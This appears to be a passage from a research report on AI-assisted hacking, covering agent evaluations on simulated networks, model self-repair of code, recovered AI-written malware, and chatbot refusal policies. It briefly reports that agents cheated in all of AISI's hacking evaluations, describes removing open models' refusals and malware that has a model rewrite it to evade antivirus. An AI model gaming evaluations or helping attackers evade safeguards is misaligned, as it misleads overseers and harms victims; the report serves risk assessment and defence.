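An agent may also fail a test only because it ran out of its budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI usually limits its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that limit, and all six every time without it. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* reports that larger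 budgets raised success rates by up to 25 per cent across seven benchmarks, and that newer models gained the most.

### RAND's challenges with an agent

RAND's follow-up to its human trial is the clearest evidence of how much an agent that runs and corrects its own code can do for someone without expertise. Sperisen and colleagues gave Claude Code the same challenges, including the harder ones that almost no one using a 2025 chatbot had solved. Running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process hung.

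Agents that correct their own code badly weaken the argument that faulty first drafts protect anyone. That argument assumes that a person has to repair the draft, so people without the skill give up. An agent makes the repairs itself, which mostly takes computing time, and the user may never see a poor first draft. In RAND's account, the remaining obstacle is installing and running Claude Code, which some non-technical people may still find daunting. Sperisen and colleagues expect that obstacle to shrink quickly, partly because chatbots can help with the installation.

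The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop, because the models had also improved, and a 2026 chatbot that couldn't run code might still have helped people more than the 2025 ones did. But the loop probably accounts for a good part of the difference, because agents in the William & Mary and IBM competition did far better than most participants using the same models. RAND's researchers also ran Claude Code themselves, so the claim that a novice could do the same is an inference, though a fairly safe one given how simple the prompts were.

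The larger uncertainty is how well agents would do against defenders. Nobody was watching RAND's targets for an attack or trying to stop one. An agent can fail 40 times under those conditions and lose only time and money, but each failure on a monitored network may alert someone.

Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, each failure has a 10 per cent chance of detection, and detection ends the attack. Even with no limit on attempts, the chance of succeeding before detection is

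0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 34 per cent

On an unwatched target it would approach 100 per cent. These numbers are invented, and an attacker can improve the odds by fixing some faults on their own computer, where no defender can see the failures. A program that doesn't parse, for example, will fail there. Faults that appear only in the target's environment are harder to find this way, so an agent's ability to correct itself is less useful when the remaining faults depend on a system that someone is monitoring.

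Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may also be helping defenders, which tests that cover only attacks leave out. They want future tests to include people or systems that can detect and respond to an attack.

### How well models repair their own code

Early research gave little reason to expect results like RAND's. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ordinary programming problems. After accounting for the computation used in repairs, the gains from having models repair their own code were often modest, varied a lot between sets of problems and were sometimes absent.

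Repairing a failed draft is worthwhile only if it is more likely to produce working code than spending the same effort on new drafts. Suppose each new draft has an independent 30 per cent chance of working. A repair that takes one request to the model must then work more than 30 per cent of the time to do better than a new draft. A repair that takes two requests, one to find the fault and one to fix it, must work more than 51 per cent of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of two new drafts works.

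Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models' poor feedback on their own code was the main limit on how well they could repair it. The gains were substantially larger when a stronger model supplied the feedback. In a small test, GPT-4 also made much better repairs with feedback from people than with its own.

Later results on isolated repairs are mixed. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, the models, mostly small or old, seldom turned a program that would not compile into a working one. PentestEval's revision test had a higher success rate, but it checked only syntax.

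Newer models look much better on whole tasks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, compared two OpenAI models on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average, compared with 27 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular had noted in *CyScenarioBench*, its earlier description of the benchmark, that models often handled single tasks well but failed to put them in order or to recover from errors their own actions had caused. The rise to 59 per cent suggests that recovery has improved, but some of the gain may come from making fewer errors to begin with, since a success rate for whole scenarios can't separate the two.

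While attacking Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, two versions of OpenAI's Astra model formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and "built or repaired their own tools", according to the technical report quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). None of AISI's earlier simulated networks had produced this kind of behaviour. For models like these, fixing a tool that fails on its first run seems to be routine.

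Agents still correct themselves poorly on some work that has no clear test. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment that gave agents six days to answer research questions from unpublished papers. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents' reviews found many of the problems that human reviewers later raised, but the agents largely failed to fix them and kept following unpromising ideas. Human reviewers rejected both of the papers they graded.

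These agents had useful feedback but failed to act on it, so a lack of feedback may no longer be the main limit. Two papers are a small sample, and research is very different from hacking. But an attack can also depend on judging when to abandon an approach, and an error message doesn't always help with that.

### Partial credit in Cybench

A test that counts only finished attacks gives the same score to an agent that stops one step short and one that never starts. Zhang and colleagues designed Cybench to distinguish between these agents. They divided each challenge into subtasks, which are questions with known answers. An agent might have to identify the file that contains a password, then the file that contains a weakness, and finally the hidden text. It gets a limited number of turns and one answer for each question, and keeps its memory as it moves to the next.

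Cybench produces three scores from this.

| Score | What the agent receives | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided performance | The challenge alone | The hidden text, right or wrong |
| Subtask-guided performance | The subtasks in order | The answer to the last subtask only |
| Subtask performance | The subtasks in order | The share of subtasks answered correctly |

In one run, GPT-4o answered four of five subtasks correctly, including the last, so it scored 4/5 for subtask performance and 1 for subtask-guided performance. It missed only the second subtask, which asked for the file with the weakness, and the third subtask then named that file. An agent working alone might never have recovered from this mistake, so the result shows that GPT-4o could do the later steps but not that it could have reached them without help.

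Partial credit of this kind helps show which steps an agent can do. But it can overstate the danger, because the questions supply part of the plan, such as what to look for next.

Cybench's original scores are now out of date. Without subtasks, the best models of 2024 solved only challenges that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes, while the hardest challenge had taken a human team almost 25 hours.

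### Steps completed in simulated networks

AISI tests agents on The Last Ones, a simulated network of about 20 computers with a 32-step route from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the route. Researchers do not tell the agent which step comes next. They give partial credit by counting the steps it completes before it succeeds or reaches its token limit.

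AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial control systems, in three of ten.

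The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all the steps in The Last Ones. That network had become so easy that it no longer distinguished the best models, and neither it nor Cooling Tower had the kind of defences a well-run company would have.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports the newest results. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route to administrative control of the research systems, so the agents had to find their own.

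| Model | Solved | Median time for a solved run | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

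Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A configuration mistake let the agents reach internal systems sooner than the designers intended, although they still had no login details. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team or AI was there to respond to an intrusion. Help Net Security also notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

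The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports him saying that Zero Energy may be better protected than many of those networks. The lack of defenders therefore weakens the test more as evidence about well-run companies than as evidence about poorly run ones.

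An attacker using a public model would normally face the safeguards that AISI switched off. Open-weight models offer less protection, because people who download them can often remove their refusals. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them four to seven months behind the leading closed models. A full run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI tested, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

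### Whether half the steps means half the danger

Opus 4.6 completed exactly half the steps in The Last Ones on average, but it never took over the network. Agents with the same average can pose very different risks. Suppose one agent always completes the first four steps of an eight-step attack and then gets stuck, while another completes all eight in half its runs and none in the rest. Both average four steps, but only the second ever completes the attack.

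AISI's April figures for Mythos Preview partly fit this pattern. The model completed roughly 220 steps over ten runs, and its three complete runs account for 96 of them. The seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Comparing the two models' overall averages, 22 and 16 steps, therefore greatly understates how much more dangerous Mythos Preview was.

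A single hard step can stop an otherwise capable agent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that an attacker has to both find a weakness and develop a way to exploit it. Skill at one is of little use without the other. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploits, but 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt from weaknesses found in the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. An agent could therefore do well on every familiar step and still fail at one that requires something new.

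The step where an agent stops doesn't always show which ability it lacks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in the ordinary office-network part, so the test did not measure its skill with industrial systems. Partial credit can understate an agent's ability in such cases, because the agent never attempts the later steps. If a person got it past the obstacle, it might handle the rest easily.

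An agent that does well on one network may still fail on another. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy. A step count can also include steps that an agent completed by cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

Irregular argues that testing tasks separately underestimates operational risk because it hides agents' failures to combine them. But if an agent passes every task and can't combine them, separate tests seem to overestimate the risk. They would underestimate it if an agent could get round a step it had failed, which is possible in a real network with several routes to the same goal.

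An unfinished attack can also do harm. An intruder who copies a customer database has already hurt the company, even if the rest of the attack fails. Scoring every step equally doesn't account for this harm or for differences in how hard the steps are.

Unfinished work may also help the next attacker. In RAND's follow-up, one model built on another model's progress against a target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could exploit systems in the same way after an incomplete repair or an unresolved break-in. Two agents that each complete a different half of an attack's steps could then succeed together.

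Continuing another model's work doesn't always help with code. *Self-Improvement*, a 2026 newsletter article, describes a harmless project to rewrite a compiler in another programming language. An attempt with OpenAI's Codex cost more than $420,000 and reached about 84 per cent compatibility with the original. Claude Opus 5.5 later completed the job for about $24,000 after abandoning that code and starting again. A better model may explain much of the difference, but the 84 per cent figure evidently overstated how close the unfinished program was to working. RAND's second model inherited progress on the target itself, where access gained by one agent can work just as well for another, whereas unfinished code may pass on a mistaken plan.

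## Faulty AI-written code found in real attacks

Investigators sometimes recover the programs that criminals used in an attack, and some of these programs look AI-written and contain obvious faults. They show what faulty code can do to real victims, which laboratory tests can't. They are also hard to interpret, because investigators usually have the code but not the conversation that produced it. People were already arguing about whether broken attack code helps anyone in the 1990s, before AI could write such code.

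### Broken exploits before language models

In 1994, security researchers often published exploits on Bugtraq, a mailing list about software weaknesses. Hobbit (1994), in *just what is full disclosure...?*, preferred to explain a weakness and leave the exploit "as an exercise", because once a script is finished, "any idiot can run it" without understanding the problem. But Hobbit also saw that someone else could write the exploit and give it to people who couldn't write it themselves.

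Other researchers published exploits that they had "intentionally left broken" to stop script kiddies, according to *A Note on Security Disclosures*, a 2000 article in the magazine *;login:*. The article also compared the release dates of several exploits, not necessarily sabotaged ones, with the number of websites that attackers defaced each day.

In June 1999, researchers released two exploits for Windows servers. Defacements rose a little at first and then very sharply over the following months. According to the article, the delay occurred because people had trouble getting the code to work early on. An exploit for a Unix file server came out that November, and defacements again rose after a delay, during which people released further versions that were more likely to work.

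An exploit for a newer version of the same file server came out in June 2000. One Bugtraq reader could not get either published version of the exploit to work, even after trying to fix one, and wondered whether a working exploit existed at all. Sebastian (2000) replied that both versions worked "after some fiddling". Defacements of Linux machines rose sharply that summer, and the ;login: article counted this exploit among those simple enough for script kiddies. The dates alone can't prove that the exploit caused the rise, because another Unix exploit came out three weeks later.

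These cases suggest that a fault can delay unskilled attackers, but only until a skilled person publishes a repair. One person then does the repair work (C in the earlier formula), and everyone else can use the working code. But AI typically gives each user a different draft, so one person's repair may not help anyone else.

A broken exploit also gives little protection if a working one is already circulating. In December 1999, Iván Arce described a published exploit as more or less "script-kid-proof", because anyone it failed for would need some skill in debugging, programming and probably cryptography. Speed (1999) warned in reply that a working exploit for the same weakness had existed since at least 1998.

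### What a security patch gives away

A security patch, an update that corrects a weakness, can help an attacker even though it contains no attack code. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, showed in 2008 that a program could use a patch to generate an attack.

Suppose that an update makes the backup program from the earlier examples reject file names longer than 200 characters. Anyone who compares the old version with the new one can guess that the old version mishandles long names. Brumley and colleagues automated this reasoning. Their software found a check that a patch had added, then calculated an input that would fail the check. In their notation, P is the old program, P′ is the patched one, and φ is a rule that classes each run as safe or unsafe. An exploit is then any input x for which

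φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe

The method produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. The researchers knew of no public exploit for three of the five weaknesses. The speed mattered because Windows Update took about a day to reach 80 per cent of computers.

Errata Security, a company that regularly studied patches in this way, objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that these were not working exploits. It said that the research automated one step of several, and that this step usually took a person a couple of minutes. In its experience, the hardest part was getting a suitable input to the faulty code, and turning a fault into control of a computer could take several more days.

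The disagreement is partly about the word "exploit", which the definition above applies to any input that makes the program do something unsafe, including crash. Three of the five exploits at first only crashed or disabled their targets, although the researchers eventually took control by repeating the attack. The other two could do harm without further work, one by reading protected files and the other by freezing the whole computer. Errata was right that the method left out much of an attacker's work, but was too dismissive of what the method achieved.

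Both sides accepted that a patch helps a skilled attacker. Errata itself thought that someone probably had a working exploit within 24 hours of any major patch. But a patch is more reliable than a model's draft, because it normally points to a real weakness, while the draft may target one that doesn't exist.

### Unit 42's 405 samples

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples, the largest published collection of AI-related malware, and found only 12 of them on the computers of customers of Palo Alto Networks, the security company that Unit 42 is part of. The other 97 per cent appeared only in places such as public collections of malware and test systems. These figures can easily give the impression that almost none of the malware works.

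The 97 per cent figure does not measure how often AI-written code fails, because a sample could work perfectly and still never reach a customer. Unit 42 included any sample in which AI was part of the program, its delivery or its branding. Many were demonstrations that researchers had written to show that a technique was possible, and some of these could attack only the computer they ran on or a private network. Others were copies that companies had uploaded to test their own defences. A third group was ordinary malware that used the name of a well-known AI product.

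Unit 42 published its results on August 25, 2026, but its records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025. The twelve therefore could not include malware that appeared after June 2025, however well it worked.

Suppose that all 405 programs worked, that criminals used a tenth of them, and that three in ten of those reached a computer Palo Alto was watching during those months. The share that Unit 42 saw would then be

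0.10 × 0.30 = 3 per cent

which is the share it reported, even though no program in the example is faulty. A real failure rate would have to start from the number of programs that attackers tried to use, and nobody has that number.

The twelve samples are not twelve successes either, because Unit 42 says that Palo Alto's products blocked them all. Nor are they all AI-written. The most widespread was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations, and Unit 42 presents it as an example of AI branding. Another sample counted because it arrived alongside AI-themed bait. Most of the twelve belonged to FunkSec, a ransomware family. (Ransomware locks a victim's files so that its operators can demand payment.)

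Unit 42's data don't fully support its conclusion that malware authors had not yet managed to use AI to get past the defences of a protected organisation. Its products can't report attacks they don't detect, and its records from customers' computers ended before some of the AI-assisted break-ins that other companies had described by August 2026.

### How investigators recognise AI-written code

A case is evidence about AI-written code only if someone can establish that a model wrote the code. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Lindsay Kaye of the security company HUMAN Security listed the signs she looks for, including a tidy comment on every function, log messages that all have the same structure, and emojis. People who write malware themselves rarely include any of these.

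None of these signs proves that a model wrote the code, as Kaye pointed out, because some people write this way too. Compiling a program also removes its comments, so compiled malware gives investigators much less evidence than a script does. Kaye still finds malware containing example code from the internet, with the placeholder names left in. A forgotten placeholder therefore suggests that the attacker copied the code, but not necessarily from a model.

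These signs are easiest to find in the work of careless people. A skilled programmer, who could get the most from a faulty draft, would probably delete the odd comments and placeholders while repairing it, and an investigator might then take the result for ordinary malware. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent attackers who used a model's code unchanged, compared with those who repaired it well.

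### Slopoly

*A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a backdoor script that X-Force, IBM's security research team, found on a victim's server in early 2026 and named Slopoly. The script was labeled "polymorphic" in its comments, but it couldn't change its own code to avoid detection, as polymorphic programs do. It also contained an unused function, possibly left over from several rounds of work with a model. X-Force called the script "mediocre at best".

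The program still worked as a backdoor, and the attackers used it to keep access to the server for more than a week. Neither fault interfered, because the unused function did nothing and the false comment could affect only someone who relied on it. An attacker who believed the comment might expect more protection from detection than the program offered, but there is no sign that this mattered here. Dasu and colleagues found that models wrote similarly false comments when given impossible requests.

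X-Force considers it likely that a model wrote Slopoly, because the code has extensive comments, careful error handling and accurate names. X-Force could not identify the model, but thought it was a less advanced one, judging by the code's quality. These features are reasonable evidence of AI authorship, though a record of the conversation with the model would be stronger.

It is harder to tell how much Slopoly helped the attackers. They belonged to an established ransomware group that had several backdoors of its own and had already installed some of them on the same victim's systems, so they would probably have kept their access without Slopoly. The group added Slopoly late in the attack, and X-Force suspects that it was testing the program. X-Force could not recover any of the commands the group sent through it. X-Force argues that AI mainly helps such groups by speeding up development,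 which is plausible, but nobody measured how long the group took to make Slopoly or how long it would have taken without a model.

### The "FULLY FIXED" script

The clearest trace of someone repairing code with a chatbot comes from an attack that *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* (Mascellino, 2026) dates to June 3, 2026. The attacker logged in to a company's server with stolen credentials and, within minutes, ran a script that listed the network's users and computers. The script's title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED".

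Huntress, the security company that investigated the attack, published the original account in *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*. Huntress thinks the code's title strongly implies that the attacker ran earlier versions, pasted the errors back into a chat and eventually copied out a version that worked. If so, the attacker was frustrated by failing code but succeeded by persisting. But models readily describe their own code as fixed, so the title alone doesn't show how many repairs there were or whether the attacker made any of them.

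The finished script still had a fault because the attacker had forgotten to replace an example server name with a real one. But the script was badly overbuilt and tried several other ways to find the server it needed before using that name, so the mistake would have mattered only if all of those had failed.

Huntress calls the script "undeniably" AI-generated. That is a little too strong, given Kaye's warning about placeholders, but the signs together are persuasive. Besides the title and the placeholder, the script had colourful messages and produced a neatly formatted report on its results, which an attacker had no obvious reason to want.

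The script probably helped the attacker only a little. Attackers can download ready-made tools that map a network, and this attacker later used a well-known tool to look for shared folders. Security software that looks for known files won't recognise a new script, which gives it one advantage over ready-made tools. But being new didn't hide this script from investigators, because Huntress recovered all of it from the server's activity logs.

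### FunkSec's rapid builds

FunkSec may be a better example of AI helping people with little skill. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) describes a group that appeared in late 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims in December, more than any other ransomware group that month. Check Point, a security company, judged the ransomware's author to be inexperienced. One member of the group had asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data.

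FunkSec's program was very repetitive. For example, it turned off security features twice in quick succession and called its file-encryption routine from five different places. Such redundancy wastes time but doesn't necessarily stop a program from working. The faults in FunkSec's code are like Slopoly's in this respect, and neither program supports the view that visibly bad code is harmless.

The evidence that AI helped is fairly good. FunkSec's public scripts contain comments in perfect English, although its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. Part of the ransomware's source code follows the same pattern. The group itself linked the ransomware's development to AI, but that claim should be treated with some caution because FunkSec exaggerated other things. Check Point found that some of the group's "stolen" data came from older leaks, so the number of victims may be far below 85.

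Unit 42 counts seven builds of the ransomware between January 1 and 6, 2025, although it lists eight, and takes this pace as a sign of AI-assisted development. The pace alone is weak evidence, because a build is just one compiled copy of a program, and a programmer can make several in an afternoon by changing a name or a setting. To calculate how much time, if any, AI saved, we would need to know how much changed between the builds and how fast the same person worked without it. The builds do show that the group could keep producing new versions, so it was not stuck on a faulty draft.

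### A low-skilled attacker with hundreds of victims

The best-documented case is a campaign that Amazon's security researchers uncovered in early 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that between January 11 and February 18, one person or a small group broke into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in over 55 countries. The campaign is well documented because the attacker left files on a server that anyone could read, including attack plans written by a model, source code and notes on what had gone wrong. The files leave little doubt that the attacker used AI, and AWS identified at least two commercial providers whose models were involved.

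AWS judged the attacker's own skill to be low to medium. The attacker's main scouting tool worked for its purpose but failed in unusual situations. The plans contained technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from what the plan assumed. According to AWS, the attacker could not debug a failed exploit or find another approach when the standard one didn't work. When a target was difficult, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

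The effort model predicts roughly this behaviour for someone with a low chance p of completing a repair, but its formula leaves out the option of trying another target. When a tool failed on one network, the attacker didn't need to repair it, because it might work on the next. To use invented numbers, a tool that works on 2 per cent of networks produces about 200 break-ins if the attacker tries 10,000. An employee with a grievance against one company has only a 2 per cent chance with the same tool, and can improve that chance only by repairing the tool or finding another one.

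The campaign is strong evidence that unskilled people can do serious harm with imperfect code. The attacker took complete databases of passwords from several organisations and targeted their backup systems, which ransomware attackers often do before locking files. But the attacker got into the firewalls through weak passwords and login pages open to the internet, and AWS saw no use of any weakness in the firewalls' software. The attack needed tools that could do simple things many times, and AI-written code was good enough for that.

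According to the attacker's notes, many of the attacks on the abandoned targets failed for reasons other than faulty code. Some targets had installed patches or closed the connections that an exploit needed, and some were running versions of software that did not have the weakness. Even a perfect exploit would have failed against them. AWS doesn't separate these failures from the ones that a better programmer could have fixed, so the case shows that an unskilled attacker gives up easily, but not how often faulty code protected a target.

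### Ransomware that can't restore files

Sometimes a fault makes malware more destructive. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) examined a ransomware service whose operators supply the program to other criminals. VECT is meant to encrypt files so that victims will pay to get them back. But it discards information needed to decrypt any file larger than 128 kilobytes, which includes most documents, databases and backups. Nobody, including the attackers, can fully restore these files.

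Check Point found the fault in every version it examined, including one from before the February 2026 release. VECT also has speed settings that do nothing and code for detecting investigators that never runs. The encryption fault is easy to miss because, during an attack, the program still runs to the end, makes the files unreadable and displays the ransom note. Only an attempt to restore a large file would reveal the problem.

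Even a cautious victim might not discover the flaw in time. The ransom note offers to decrypt up to four small files as a demonstration. If those files are under 128 kilobytes, the demonstration will succeed, even though most of the victim's important data can no longer be recovered.

Whether this code works depends on the user's goal. The fault is serious for a criminal who wants repeat business, because victims have no reason to pay once they know that paying won't restore their files, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to hurt a former employer. A grader who tested whether the files could be restored would count VECT as a failure, even though the victim would be worse off than if it had worked.

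The fault may not have reduced VECT's income yet. Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns* quotes the group's claim to have attacked 154 organisations and received "tens of successful payments" within two months. Nobody has confirmed either figure, and Check Point found only two victims on the group's website in April.

There is also little evidence that AI wrote VECT. Check Point raises the possibility only to explain an unusual list of countries in which the program will not run, and it offers the reuse of old code as an equally possible explanation. VECT therefore shows what a serious fault can do in practice, but it is a poor example of faulty AI-written code.

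The evidence of AI use is slightly stronger for Sicarii, another ransomware service. Computer Weekly reported that it creates a new pair of keys each time it runs, then discards the private key needed for decryption. Halcyon, a security company that specialises in ransomware, had moderate confidence that Sicarii's developers may have used AI tools. Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026) reports that an operator admitted using AI for the group's website, but this does not show whether AI wrote the ransomware.

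Check Point described Sicarii as credible ransomware in its analysis and did not mention the missing key. It may have studied a different version, since one account had uploaded about 250 files to VirusTotal, most of them apparently variants of Sicarii and programs that load it. Still, if professional analysts can describe the encryption in detail without mentioning such a fault, an inexperienced criminal could easily overlook it.

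People also make these mistakes without AI. Admin By Request, a security company, lists several other ransomware families that mishandled encryption keys, and it attributes the older mistakes to developers who understood the basics. One of the families, Prometheus, used keys so weak that IBM could build a tool to restore the files. A fault in encryption may therefore destroy the victim's data or make it recoverable, and neither outcome shows that a model wrote the code.

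### What attackers ask models to fix

Investigators who recover malware seldom see what its makers asked an AI model to do, but the companies that run the models can. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how government-backed hackers and criminals used Gemini, Google's model. Several asked for help with their own programs. APT41, a group backed by the Chinese government, wanted help with code for several tools, including one for controlling computers it had broken into. Here the attackers supplied an imperfect draft for Gemini to improve, whereas usually the model writes the draft.

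Other users asked for help with individual parts of an attack. A group with suspected links to China used Gemini for several stages of an intrusion, including work on cloud systems the group did not know well. The developers METR studied also found AI more useful on unfamiliar work. A model may therefore do more than save skilled attackers a few hours when they work in areas where they are closer to novices.

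Attackers who ask a company's chatbot to repair their code can expose their operations to that company. TEMP.Zagros, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, asked Google's Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign. Attackers can avoid this risk by running a model on their own computers.

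Google also found malware that requests code from a model while running. One program, PROMPTFLUX, was meant to have Gemini rewrite it regularly so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Its developers had switched off the self-rewriting function in some versions, and Google concluded that the program could not yet break into a device. PROMPTFLUX was clearly unfinished, but its use of Gemini doesn't show that a model wrote it.

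APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used another program, PROMPTSTEAL, in real attacks on targets in Ukraine to collect documents and information about computers. PROMPTSTEAL got the necessary commands from an open model and ran them without checking them. Nobody was there to repair a faulty answer, the same situation that Netskope's reliability tests covered. The commands performed simple tasks, on which models make the fewest mistakes. Google does not report how often the commands failed.

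Google's records of Gemini use are much stronger evidence that attackers used AI than an analyst's judgement based on tidy code comments. But they seldom show what happened next. For example, North Korean hackers tried to get Gemini to write code for stealing cryptocurrency. Google closed their account but does not say whether they obtained any code or whether it worked.

### Failed attacks leave few traces

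Successful attacks are much more likely to come to light than failed ones, because a program that crashes on its author's computer will rarely reach anyone who investigates attacks. In an invented example, 1,000 people try to use AI-written malware, and the code works for 100 of them and fails for 900. If investigators learn of half the successes and 1 per cent of the failures, they will know of 50 successes and 9 failures. About 85 per cent of the cases they know of will involve code that worked, even though the code failed for 90 per cent of the people who tried it.

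Cases like Slopoly can show that imperfect code is sometimes good enough to help attackers. They can't show how often, so they give almost no support to the claim that it usually helps.

Most of the reports also come from security companies, which benefit when a threat seems serious and their products seem able to stop it. Unit 42's statement that Palo Alto's products blocked every sample is hard for an outsider to check, and Huntress recommends the kind of monitoring it sells. Findings that don't help these companies' sales deserve more trust. IBM had little commercial reason to call Slopoly mediocre, and Palo Alto had little commercial reason to report that real attacks with AI-related malware were rare.

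Criminal cases could provide some of the missing evidence, because police can seize a suspect's computer and compare the chats with the drafts and the finished program. Investigators could learn what a person with a grievance and no technical background asked for, how many versions failed and whether anyone else helped. But prosecutions also tend to begin with an attack that somebody noticed. An angry employee who asks a chatbot for malicious code, gets a program that crashes and gives up may leave nothing behind except the chat. The company that runs the model may have a copy, but it would not know whether the person ever ran the code.

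## How refusal policies treat partly correct help

The company behind a chatbot has to decide what its model may answer before anyone runs the code. It can refuse every request for malicious code, whether or not the code would work, or it can decide based on how much the answer would help the person asking. Faults in the code could matter a great deal under the second policy, because a program that fails may help an attacker less.

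### From judging requests to judging answers

OpenAI has moved towards judging the model's answer rather than the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that ChatGPT's models traditionally learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's intent. This works well for openly malicious requests but can fail when the intent is unclear. It suits cybersecurity especially badly, because attackers and defenders need much of the same information, and a general answer may be safe where a detailed one is not.

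With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe completions as an alternative to either complying or refusing outright. The model gives as much help as the safety rules allow. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. That person may be planning a party or building a bomb, so a model that can only comply or refuse may help the bomb-maker or turn away the party planner.

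In a safe completion, the model deliberately leaves out part of the help, whereas faulty code is incomplete by accident and may be missing only a single bracket.

### Why a model cannot count on its code failing

Even if broken code were harmless, a model could not safely answer malicious requests whenever it expected to get them wrong, because models are poor judges of their own code. Dasu and colleagues found that models often present made-up code without any warning. Whether code works can also depend on the computer running it, which the model never sees, as it did in Netskope's tests on virtual machines.

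Even a model that knew its code was broken would not know what the user could do with it. If q is the chance that the code works as written and r is the chance that the user can repair it when it doesn't, then

chance of ending up with working code = q + (1 − q) × r

Suppose that q, the chance that a draft works without repair, is 20 per cent. A user who can repair three in ten faulty drafts ends up with working code 44 per cent of the time, and a user whose agent can repair nine in ten does so 92 per cent of the time. A model that used only q to assess the danger would badly underestimate it in both cases.

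A rule that relied on failure would also go out of date quickly, as GPT-5's much better results in Netskope's cloud test suggest.

### Irregular's five parameters

The framework by Linder and colleagues at Irregular is the most detailed public proposal for deciding which hacking requests to refuse. Security experts wrote sample requests, from harmless to plainly malicious, and labelled them by their technical content, ignoring what the user claimed to want. The researchers then looked for pairs of requests that had the same labels but seemed to deserve different decisions. They refined the labels until they found no more obvious pairs, which left five parameters.

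| Parameter | What it measures | Lowest and highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Almost none; nearly all of it |
| Offensive Risk | The harm that could follow if the user meant harm | Negligible; catastrophic |
| Technical Complexity | The security expertise that the answer shows | Non-expert; expert with about ten years' experience or more |
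| Defensive Benefit | How far the answer could improve someone's security | Negligible; essential |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users make such requests | Almost never; routinely |

A company can combine the ratings into whatever policy it likes. The strictest sample policy allows a request only if its Offensive Risk is low and its Defensive Benefit is at least moderate. Linder and colleagues say this would block many useful defensive requests, and they do not recommend any particular policy.

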